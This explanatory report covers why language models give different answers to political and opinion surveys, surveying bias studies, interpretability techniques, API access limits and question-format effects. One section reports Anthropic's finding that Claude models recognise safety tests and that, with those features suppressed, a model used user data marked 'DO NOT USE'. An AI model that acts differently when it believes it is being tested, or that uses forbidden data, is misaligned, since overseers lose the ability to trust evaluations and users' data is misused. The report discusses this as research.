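# Explaining why language models differ in their survey answers from attention patterns and internal representations

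## What a model's survey answer is and how it is computed

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on these models, and they often differ in their answers to the same question about taxes, immigration or religion. Since about 2023, researchers have measured how much they differ, mostly with questions from opinion surveys written for people. Fewer researchers look for the cause inside the models, in the numbers the models compute between the question and the answer.

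*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), prompted by Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026, measured six models' positions on 107 political issues. It combined each issue with 77 writing tasks (such as an essay, a press release or a tweet) and three framings (neutral, in favour and against), which made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in all. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each text from +2 (wholly in favour of the proposal) through 0 (balanced) to −2 (wholly against it). A model's position on an issue was its average score across the neutrally framed tasks.

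On the proposal that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 produced 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, and it refused three times. Its position, excluding the refusals, is (2×11 + 1 − 17 − 2×20) / 74, or −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83. There was a similarly wide gap on a duty for health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, where Grok scored +1.22 and the others averaged −0.03.

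*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) summarized these results as five models near the centre of Swedish politics and one, Grok, apart. This is roughly right about Grok, whose ranking of the issues had an average correlation of 0.63 with the other models' rankings, against 0.77 to 0.82 for the rest. Chalmers also mentions that OpenAI's GPT produced mostly balanced text, as it did on 77 of the 107 issues, but not that GPT's scores were further from the other models' scores, on average, than Grok's were (0.43 points against 0.35). The finding that models are "near the centre" is weaker than it sounds, because the party positions, available for 97 of the issues, come from Swedish online voting guides that placed each party at ±1 or ±2 and never at 0. A model that hedged on everything would therefore come out closest to whichever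 party had the mildest positions. All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, but within each model, no difference between its distances to the parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The scores also came from a single model's reading of the texts, and human coders had not yet finished checking a sample.

The Washington Post used a different method and got a different result when it put political questions to six models. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%. Grok leaned left more often than not, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. A GPT model was therefore among the more one-sided in this test, although one was the most balanced of six in the other. The tests used different model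 versions, languages and questions, so the two results may both be correct, but neither measures a fixed political position.

To explain why Grok stands apart in Sweden, Moa Johansson, a co-author of the study, points to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. That may well be true, but it concerns a company's aims and leaves open what differs in the network. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against treating such patterns as direct evidence of a model's ideology, because safety policies, hidden instructions, training data and later training could each produce them. They sent their prompts through a relay service and got back only text, which is not enough to tell these causes apart.

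### Attitudes without beliefs

Social psychologists distinguish explicit attitudes, which come from deliberate thought, from implicit ones, which arise automatically. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) compared how people and models judge an urban variety of Dutch. They note that the distinction means something different for models, where the terms describe only the researcher's method and not a mental process. "Explicit" means that the researcher asked directly, and "implicit" that the researcher used an indirect task such as word association.

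A model's *expressed attitude* is its tendency to favour certain answers to opinion questions. The term does not imply that the model holds a belief. Researchers usually measure this tendency with the *opinion distribution*, the share of answers, or of probability, that falls on each option of a survey question.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used this measure in the first large survey of models, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls. For each question, they recorded the probability that the next token would be "A", "B", "C" and so on, rather than collecting written answers. They excluded the refusal option and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. They compared the result with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within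 it. Their distance measure accounts for the order of the options, so "a fair amount" counts as closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" does.

Each of the 60 groups was closer to the general public than any of the nine models was. One model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, whereas people in any group are divided. These models are long obsolete, but researchers still read opinion distributions off next-word probabilities. Santurkar and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not regard models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting those of the people who shaped them.

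Later that year Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did the same with 2,556 questions from international surveys and one model from Anthropic. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Durmus and colleagues caution that survey designers wrote these questions for people, so they have limited validity as measures of a model, and that a model's answers can shift with the wording and the order of the options.

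### From the question to the probabilities

The democracy question also illustrates how a model computes such a number. Suppose the prompt contains the question, followed by the options "(A) a good democracy" and "(B) a strong economy", and ends with "Answer: (", so the natural continuation is a letter.

The model first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. A table of learned vectors, the embedding matrix, supplies a list of numbers for each token, typically a few thousand of them. This list is the starting value of the *residual stream*: the running vector at each token position, to which every layer of the network adds its output. Llama 3.1 8B, a much-studied model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each has two parts. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying models from the inside, layer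 *l* does this (normalisation steps left out):

$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{feedforward}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

The attention part consists of several *attention heads*, 32 per layer in Llama 3.1 8B. A head is a component that copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. For the current position *i* it computes a weight for each position *j* up to and including *i*, and then adds up what it takes from each:

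$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

Here *q* and *k* are vectors that the head derives from the residual stream at the two positions, and *d* is their length. The weights α, called the head's *attention pattern*, determine how much the head copies from each position, and the matrix *W<sub>OV</sub>* determines what it copies. A head can therefore put nearly all its weight on the word "economy" and still add nothing relevant to the answer.

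The feed-forward part processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a large matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers often describe it as a memory, in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second adds the information associated with that pattern during training.

After the last layer, the model uses only the vector at the final position to predict the next token. The *unembedding* matrix turns this vector into one score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, including "A" and "B". Every head and feed-forward layer only adds to the residual stream, so researchers can trace a logit back to the parts that contributed to it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests this in three base models (models trained only to predict text) of three to four billion parameters. On a task where the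 models learned labels from examples, the contributions of all heads and feed-forward layers summed to within 0.05 of the model's answer logit. With the *logit lens*, researchers apply the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to see which tokens would score highest if the computation stopped there.

The last step turns logits into probabilities by means of the *softmax* function. Restricted to the options of a survey question, with logits *z*, it reads:

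$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in \text{options}} e^{z_j}}$$

With two options only the gap between the logits counts, because the formula reduces to *p<sub>A</sub>* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(z<sub>A</sub> − z<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). If the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 0.7, then e<sup>0.7</sup> is about 2.01, and "A" gets 2.01/3.01 of the probability, or 67%, against 33% for "B". Now let three invented models answer the democracy question, and score the answer as +1 for "a good democracy" and −1 for "a strong economy":

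| Logit gap (A minus B) | Probability of A | Probability of B | Survey score | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 67% | 33% | +0.34 | A |
| 2.2 | 90% | 10% | +0.80 | A |
| −0.4 | 40% | 60% | −0.20 | B |

How different two models appear depends on what the researcher records. If only the most likely answer is kept, the models with gaps of 0.7 and 2.2 look the same, while those with gaps of 0.7 and −0.4 give opposite answers, even though the second pair is closer together (1.1 apart rather than 1.5). Probabilities can also mislead, because the same change in the gap can shift them by different amounts. Raising the gap from 0 to 0.7 moves 17 percentage points from "B" to "A". The same increase would move less than one point in the Anthropic model of 2023, which had a gap of about 4.3 if all its remaining probability was on democracy. Studies of a model's internals therefore often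 report logits as well as probabilities.

To write an essay, a model repeats this computation for every token, up to about a thousand times per text in the Swedish study, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A single-letter survey answer is the simplest case, which is a large part of why it appeals to people who want to trace what caused an answer.

### How the letter comes about

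To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to favour one option's content and produce the letter that belongs to it. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that these are separate steps in two *instruct models* (text predictors further trained to follow instructions), Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. In the middle layers, they could tell which option the model would choose from the residual stream at the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer" appeared. When they shuffled the letters but kept the options in the same order, the activity at that line break still revealed the chosen option's position but no longer its letter. The letter became readable only in late layers, at the tokens just before the answer.

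Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, traced the choice of letter at the final token position in three other small models to the attention heads of one to three middle layers. In Olmo 7B Instruct, these heads were mainly in layer 24 of 32. Later layers mostly raised the score of the letter already chosen. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, traced the choice to a handful of heads in models from four families, and to a single dominant head in their Llama 3 model. These heads copy whichever option they attend to, and a persuasive passage in the prompt changes the answer mainly by changing which option they attend to.

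All this work used questions with a right answer, about colours, school science or general knowledge. Models plausibly process opinion questions in the same way, since the format is the same, but these experiments do not establish that. If models do, two of them could give different survey answers either because they favour different content or because they favour the same content but attach letters to it differently. Only the first would be a difference in expressed attitude in any interesting sense.

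### The main techniques

To find out which it is, researchers need the model's *activations*, the vectors of numbers that its parts produce for a given input. A *probe* is a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict some property from these vectors. For example, to learn whether a language model encodes a speaker's political side, researchers would collect its activations for many labelled speeches, fit a probe on most of them and test it on the rest. Accurate predictions on the rest would show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, which is why Zhang and colleagues rate probing as weak evidence about causes.

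*Activation patching* gives stronger evidence. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that lead to different answers, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and sees whether the answer follows. A common measure, which Wong and colleagues use, is the share of the effect that the copied activation restores:

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

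ℓ is the logit of the original answer. The clean run supplies the activation, and the corrupt run receives it. If ℓ is 3 in the clean run, 1 in the corrupt run and 2.5 after patching, the activation restores 75% of the effect.

*Ablation* removes a component or a direction from the computation, by setting it to zero or to its average value, to see what depends on it. Like patching, it requires a separate run of the model for each part tested, which takes a lot of compute when the model has a thousand heads.

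*Steering* adds a direction to the model's activations while it generates text, to shift the output in a chosen way. The usual method takes the average activation over prompts that show a trait, subtracts the average over prompts that show its opposite, and adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream. If the model's answers change, this shows that the direction can affect them, but not that it normally does so without steering.

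The trouble with all four is that one has to know where to look, and a single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to sort this out. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation *x* as a sum of a few *features* out of a large learned dictionary, usually 16 to 128 times as large as the activation is long:

$$a = \sigma(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = a W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

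Each row of *W<sub>dec</sub>* is one feature, a direction that often has a meaning people can name, and the corresponding entry of *a* is its strength for this input. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second, with weight λ, penalises using many features at once. The reconstruction is never perfect, so findings about features may miss some of the information in *x*. A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained jointly on two models so that researchers can compare their features directly.

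### What would count as an explanation

Suppose two models answer the democracy question with logit gaps of 0.7 and −0.4, a difference of 1.1, and the proposed cause is an internal direction that separates left from right. The first step is to check whether both models have that direction. If a probe finds it in only one, the difference may lie in what the models encode, although the other model might hold the same information in a form that a linear probe can't detect. If the probe finds it in both, the difference must lie elsewhere, perhaps in how strongly this question activates the direction or in how later layers use it.

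The answer must also depend on the direction, which a researcher can test by ablation. If removing the direction changes neither gap, the information is present but does not affect this answer.

Ablating a direction may clearly change both models' answers without changing the difference between them. Suppose ablation lowers one model's gap from 0.7 to 0.2 and the other's from −0.4 to −0.9. Both answers depend on the direction, but the models are still 1.1 apart, so the direction doesn't explain why they disagree. If the gaps had instead gone to 0.0 and −0.3, the difference would have shrunk to 0.3, and the direction would account for 0.8 of the original 1.1, or a little over 70%. This share is only an estimate, because the parts of a network interact and later layers can partly compensate for the ablation.

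## What open weights allow that a closed API does not

Probing, patching, ablation and steering all require a copy of the model whose internals the researcher can access. Most people use the best-known chatbots' models through an app or an *API*, a service that takes a prompt over the internet and sends back the output while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Several levels of access lie between this and complete openness, and each lets researchers answer a question about two models that they couldn't answer at the previous level.

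| What the researcher gets | Example | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | GPT-6 Astra | Do the models' answers differ, and how consistently? |
| Text and token probabilities | GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off | How large is the difference on each option, including options the models rarely choose? |
| Weights | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | Which internal states does the difference depend on? |
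| Weights from several stages of training | Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct (two stages only) | When did the difference appear? |
| All of these and the training data | Olmo | Which training texts could have produced it? |

### Text and probabilities

Text alone is enough to show that two models differ. If a model answers the same question *n* times, the share of answers that choose an option estimates that option's probability *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a model that chooses "a good democracy" 67% of the time, the estimate is accurate to within about 9 percentage points (at 95% confidence) with 100 answers, 3 points with 1,000, and 1 point with about 8,500. An API that returns token probabilities gives *p* in a single request. This helps most with rare answers. For example, the Anthropic model of 2023 that gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35% would have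 chosen it about once in 74 tries.

The early surveys by Santurkar, Durmus and their colleagues relied on such probabilities, but the leading APIs have largely stopped returning them. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities) only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option, but the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do, so those two presumably still return probabilities. An opinion distribution also requires the probabilities of alternative tokens, which the API may not always return. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but failed with a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4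 but not from its smaller version.

The other large developers offer less. xAI's *Chat Completions* lists log-probabilities as unsupported for Grok 4.20 and newer models, and the service ignores requests for them without returning an error. Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). The reply to J_Kvt's question on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, said that their absence from the 3.X models was intended. A user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports that they had worked for Gemini 3.1 Pro until the day of the post, so a study that was using them could have lost its measure partway through.

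Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Claude. The page lists the request as ignored and the field as always empty. On Claude 4.7 and later, the interface also rejects any *temperature* below 1. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so lower values make the most likely answer more frequent. This restriction does little harm to surveys, because at temperature 1 the model samples answers in proportion to its own probabilities. However, a second fixed setting cuts off the least likely tokens, which together make up about 1% of the probability, so very rare answers may never appear.

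Probabilities are also less useful for models that reason before they answer. Once such a model has written a paragraph in favour of democracy, it may put nearly all its probability on the pro-democracy answer, even if its reasoning on another run would have led to a different one. Researchers then have to sample many complete runs to estimate the model's distribution of opinions, even if they have the weights.

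Text and probabilities can't show where in the network a difference arises, because many combinations of contributions from heads and feed-forward layers add up to the same logit. If two models have logit gaps of 0.7 and −0.4, the difference might come from heads that attend to different options or from feed-forward layers that add different associations with economic growth.

Experiments with prompts can show which changes to a prompt affect the answers, but not how they do so inside the model. If a researcher adds a party label to a random half of the prompts and the answers shift, the label caused the shift. With a closed API, researchers can't even be sure they know the whole prompt, because the provider may add hidden instructions. This is one of the explanations that Bruinsma and colleagues could not rule out for Grok.

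### Weights, checkpoints and training data

With the weights, a researcher controls the entire input, can read every activation, and can change an activation and run the model again. Downloaded weights also stay the same, so anyone can still repeat an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with exactly the same parameters. By contrast, OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024. That model typically put over 99% of its probability on one option, and outsiders can no longer check why.

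Open weights show only the result of training. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) used a crosscoder to compare open models and reports a feature for rhetoric aligned with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3 8B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. The method can't determine whether the developers intended the feature or it came indirectly from the training data.

Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, can help narrow down when a model acquired a preference. If a model has no preference on the democracy question as a base model and a clear one as an instruct model, it acquired the preference in post-training. Many developers publish both versions. The Allen Institute for AI publishes many more checkpoints for its Olmo models, along with the training data and code. Researchers can use these to find the interval in which a preference emerged and look up what the model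 was trained on at that time. This probably works best when the preference emerges as training moves from one stage to the next. Within the first and longest stage, developers usually mix their data thoroughly, so any two intervals contain much the same kinds of text.

With the training data, researchers can search directly for the source of a model's attitude, though searching trillions of tokens is hard. The institute's tool OLMoTrace finds passages in the data that match a model's output word for word. A match shows that the phrase was in the training data, but not that it gave the model its attitude. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without the suspected texts and repeat the survey. Repeating the first stage of training is very expensive, but a well-funded university group could afford to repeat only the post-training.

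### Tools and their costs

At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 GB and fit on a single graphics processor. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB, more than many data-centre processors can hold. This is probably a major reason most studies of attitudes use models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The disk space needed to store activations depends on which ones the researcher keeps. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream at one token position has 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, or 262 kB at two bytes per number. For the 1,498 Pew questions in the survey by Santurkar and colleagues, storing only the final positions would take about 0.4 GB, and storing all positions would take about 39 GB if a question takes 100 tokens. The essays in the Swedish study would take much more, up to 6.5 TB per model for 24,717 prompts with up to a thousand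 tokens of output each. A study that looked for political position in congressional tweets produced 6.6 TB.

Attention patterns grow even faster with text length, because each head computes a weight for every pair of positions. The model's 1,024 heads produce about 10 MB of weights for a 100-token question and about 1 GB for a 1,000-token essay, which is four times the size of the essay's residual stream. So researchers tend to save only a few layers or positions, or to compute what they need while the model runs and discard the rest.

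Sparse autoencoders add a cost of their own. As Zhang and colleagues explain, researchers train one separately for each place in the network, such as the residual stream or the attention output of a given layer. One with 131,072 features for Llama 3.1 8B has over a billion parameters, an eighth of the model itself. Few university groups could cover a whole model this way, so most rely on ready-made collections:

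- Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, has more than 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, including every layer of the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its successor of December 2025 covers Gemma 3 up to 27 billion, and Google DeepMind says that it took about 110 petabytes of stored data to make.
- Llama Scope has 256 for Llama 3.1 8B. Its makers trained them on the base model, so anyone who uses them on the instruct model should first check that they still reconstruct its activations well.

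Neuronpedia, a public website, lets users browse such features and see the texts that activate each one most strongly, along with a description usually written by a language model. These descriptions need checking, because a feature labeled "conservative politics" may respond to the names of American politicians and have no effect on the model's answers.

Researchers without suitable hardware can study the internals of open-weight models through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service funded by the US National Science Foundation. They write code with NNsight, a Python library for reading and changing activations, and NDIF runs it on models hosted on its own servers. Developers of commercial APIs could also give remote access to their models' internals but choose not to.

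Interpretability methods are slowly becoming practical for larger models. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) studies trained lenses, which refine the logit lens by first learning to translate an activation into the form the unembedding matrix takes as input. Applying that matrix directly to the activation can give a poor picture of the model's final prediction. Earlier work had stopped at 20 billion parameters, partly because a full translation matrix for a vector of length *d* has *d*² entries. The paper replaces this matrix with the identity plus a product of two thin matrices, which needs only 2*dr* entries for a small *r*, or about 3% as many when *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 64.

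They fitted 482 lenses to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, six per layer and two more. They also ran eight training steps on a 405-billion-parameter model, which showed that training is possible at that size but did not produce usable lenses. They found that the parts of a network where a behaviour is easiest to see are not necessarily those where an intervention changes it most, and that the most effective interventions were outside the attention heads. Their case studies concerned matters such as toxic language rather than opinions, but the result suggests that looking for the cause of an attitude in attention heads alone could miss it.

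### What developers learn from their own closed models

Developers have full access to their own models, and some publish what they find. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* examines whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers compared versions of the model from different points in training and found features that responded more strongly to test scenarios as training went on, including one they called "Fake or suspicious content".

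Next, they suppressed these features and reran the tests. In one scenario the model had to train a content filter and had access to 4.1 million samples of user data marked "DO NOT USE". It normally did not use the samples, but with the "fake or suspicious" feature suppressed it did, while writing that this violated the policy. Suppressing such features made unethical behaviour more common across the tests, though no more common than in the older Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1.

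The researchers then tested whether the features also explained the model's behaviour when nobody interfered with it. They collected ten responses to each of 100 test prompts, using an earlier version of the model because the final version voiced its suspicions too often for the comparison. The features' activations only weakly predicted which responses were misaligned, and Anthropic concludes that they account for a "small but nonzero fraction" of the variation. Similarly, suppressing a political feature might change a model's answers dramatically even though the feature explains little of why that model normally differs from another.

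Outsiders can't repeat this analysis. They could send similar prompts to the API and count how often the model mentions being tested, but they can't compare it with earlier versions or inspect and suppress its features. They depend on what Anthropic decides to publish, and these experiments were about the model's behavior in safety tests, not its political opinions. Anthropic has continued this kind of work on later models, for example by monitoring activations at large scale on transcripts from reinforcement learning.

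According to Anthropic, the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use. A multiple-choice poll question looks much more like an evaluation than a normal conversation, so a model might answer it differently from how it answers a user's question on the same topic. However, Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour.

### Do findings on small open models carry over?

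Research on attitudes mostly uses models much smaller and older than those behind the leading chatbots. Meta released Llama 3.1 8B, for example, in July 2024. Studies of such models also tend to take a single letter straight after the question as the model's answer, whereas the leading chatbots often reason before answering.

The techniques seem to carry over, since Anthropic found features with recognisable meanings and clear effects in a large commercial model. Broad mechanisms may too, since the small groups of heads that Sun, Wiegreffe and their colleagues found behind multiple-choice answers appeared in several models, though in different places. There is less reason to expect particular political content to carry over, so a political feature in Llama is weak evidence about Grok. Although Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are about the same size, the crosscoder found politically charged features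 in each that it did not find in the other.

Researchers can test this further without access to closed weights. Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, so researchers can check whether a finding holds in larger models from the same developer. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models, GPT-OSS and Gemma. These may resemble the companies' closed models more than Llama does, though nobody outside the companies knows how closely.

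A finding about an open model's internals can also yield a prediction that researchers can test on a closed model's text output. Suppose a small open model leans left on a survey only because certain attention heads raise the probability of the letter "A", and "A" is the left-leaning option. Its lean should then disappear when researchers shuffle the options. Anyone can run the same test on a closed model through its API. If the closed model still leans left after the shuffling, a preference for one letter can't fully explain its lean. If the lean disappears, the same mechanism becomes plausible, though a preference for the first option would produce the same result.

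## How the question format shapes the answer

A preference for the letter "A" is common enough in language models to distort a survey. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, measured it in 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly census survey on topics such as sex, income and health insurance, and read the answers off next-token probabilities, as Santurkar and colleagues had done. They then repeated each question with the answers in every possible order, up to a limit, keeping the letters in place.

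If a model responded only to the content, each letter would get an equal share of the probability on average across the orders. *A-bias* is the departure from that share, where *k* is the number of options:

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

On a two-option question, A-bias ranges from −0.5 for a model that never picks "A" to 0.5 for one that always does. All 43 models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with at most a few billion parameters, and instruct models were about as biased as base models. The bias remained when the researchers moved the letter "A" away from the first position, so it can't be only a preference for the first option.

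Before averaging over the orders, base models differed widely in how evenly they spread probability across the options, and larger models spread it more evenly. After averaging, nearly all of them gave close to equal probability to every option on every question, even on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most Americans answer no. Instruct models departed further from equal probabilities, but not reliably towards the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

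Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the differences between models came largely from order and label bias. They found a related problem in the opinion surveys used by Santurkar, Durmus and their colleagues: a model tends to look most similar to whichever group's answers are most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to Americans who were poorer, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic, which are also the groups with the most evenly divided answers.

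### Order effects in newer models

The newest models in that study, GPT-4 and Llama 3, are now more than two years old. Later work still finds order effects, but not always in the same direction. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that Rupprecht and colleagues put World Values Survey questions to 18 models in 334,800 simulated interviews, and that almost all the models favoured options near the end of the list. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports a similar tendency. Reversing the answer scale moved the average answer by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

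*CCD-Bench* (2025) instead found a slight preference for the first option. It gave 17 models 2,182 dilemmas with ten options each, and every option represented a cultural region. It rated the position effect as negligible on a standard measure of association, which seems to understate the effect a little. When models chose the option for Confucian Asia, that option was listed first in 15.6% of cases, compared with the 10% expected if position made no difference.

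Models can also differ in the direction of other format effects. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 leaned slightly towards agreeing with statements, while the 13-billion-parameter version leaned towards disagreeing. *GYROval* (2026), which reviews this literature, describes the size of option-order bias as well established but its direction as disputed.

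When comparing models, the direction of the order bias is the bigger concern. A bias that all models shared would shift their answers together, but if one model favours early options and another favours late ones, the same questionnaire shifts their answers in opposite directions. Averages over many questions can hide this. In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the options moved a summary measure only from 0.570 to 0.584, although the order affected the underlying answers.

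### Forced choice and free text

The Political Compass Test asks people to agree or disagree, strongly or not, with 62 statements about politics and society, and offers no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given the test to language models and found that 10 had instructed the models to pick an option.

Without that instruction, many models didn't pick one. Of the ten models that Röttger and colleagues tested, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one for 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, 63 contained arguments for both sides, and only 6 were refusals. The researchers then tried four instructions of increasing force, the last of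 which warned that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. Mistral then always complied, but the two GPT-4 models still gave almost no valid answers. Forcing a choice therefore discards what some models would normally write, to a different extent for each model.

Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion rather than how it "perceives" a statement moved its position on the test's two axes by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

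Röttger and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and Mistral write short texts, such as a blog post, about each statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did so with 23. No statement shifted from disagreement to agreement. This one-sided pattern looks more like an effect of the format than of the topics. The multiple-choice prompt listed "strongly disagree" first, and the researchers did not vary the order, so a preference for later options may have contributed. The free-text prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so the experiment doesn't test how answers change when models are free not to take one. Most changes on economic questions were to the right in free text, so the multiple-choice format may account for some of the left lean that researchers report in instruct models.

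Newer open models more readily follow instructions to choose one option. When *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) told models to give only one choice, between 0.3% and 1.8% of the English answers were unusable, though Persian produced many more. Answers can still vary with the prompt when models comply. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) found that prompt phrasing shifted scores significantly, whereas generation settings such as temperature had little effect.

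*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the forced format as a practical basis for large comparisons and cites evidence that models lean the same way across different political tests. This is fair evidence about questionnaires, but it doesn't settle whether models lean the same way in other formats. Some recent studies therefore use more than one format. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) collects multiple-choice answers and texts of up to 50 words, which three other models score without knowing which model wrote them.

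### Eight ways to get an answer

Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight methods of getting survey answers from open-weight models. Each prompt described a real survey participant and asked the model to predict that person's answer. The participants came from four surveys:

- the 2016 American National Election Study (4,270 people, vote choice);
- the German Longitudinal Election Study of 2017 (1,976 people, vote choice);
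- the same German study in 2025 (6,771 people, vote choice);
- a 2021 Pew survey (500 people, seven questions on social change).

Ahnert and colleagues tested Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including two Qwen models that they also tested in reasoning mode. They presented the options as full text or with letters, in the original or reverse order, and collected 32 million answers.

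The table shows how well a model's answers agreed across these four presentations, measured by Fleiss's κ (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The last column shows how much each method improved predictions of the 2025 German election over the first method, measured by an F1 score that runs from 0 to 1 and weights every party equally.

| Method | What the researcher records | κ, 7–8 billion parameters | κ, 32–70 billion | F1, Germany 2025 |
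|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Probabilities of the first token | 0.23 | 0.27 | baseline |
| First-token restricted | The same, with only valid options allowed | 0.15 | 0.53 | +0.07 |
| Answer prefix | The same, after the words "My answer is" | 0.24 | 0.32 | +0.06 |
| Restricted choice | One valid option in a fixed template | 0.49 | 0.74 | +0.22 |
| Restricted reasoning | Reasoning, then one valid option | 0.48 | 0.69 | +0.20 |
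| Verbalized distribution | A percentage the model writes for each option | 0.41 | 0.60 | +0.22 |
| Open-ended classification | Free text, which the same model assigns to an option | 0.54 | 0.76 | +0.18 |
| Open-ended distribution | Free text, which the same model turns into percentages | 0.45 | 0.69 | +0.18 |

In the last column, the improvements from the two other token methods are not statistically significant, but those from the remaining five methods are. Restricted choice raised the score by 0.15 on the American election, while no method raised it by more than 0.05 on the Pew questions.

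The method also changed the predicted opinion distributions of whole groups, such as women or the residents of one state. Ahnert and colleagues measured the error as the share of answers that would need to move to another option to match the real distribution. For the 2025 German election, verbalized distributions reduced this error by 30 percentage points compared with first-token probabilities. For the American election, the reduction was 3 points and not statistically significant. Letting models reason before answering did not consistently help.

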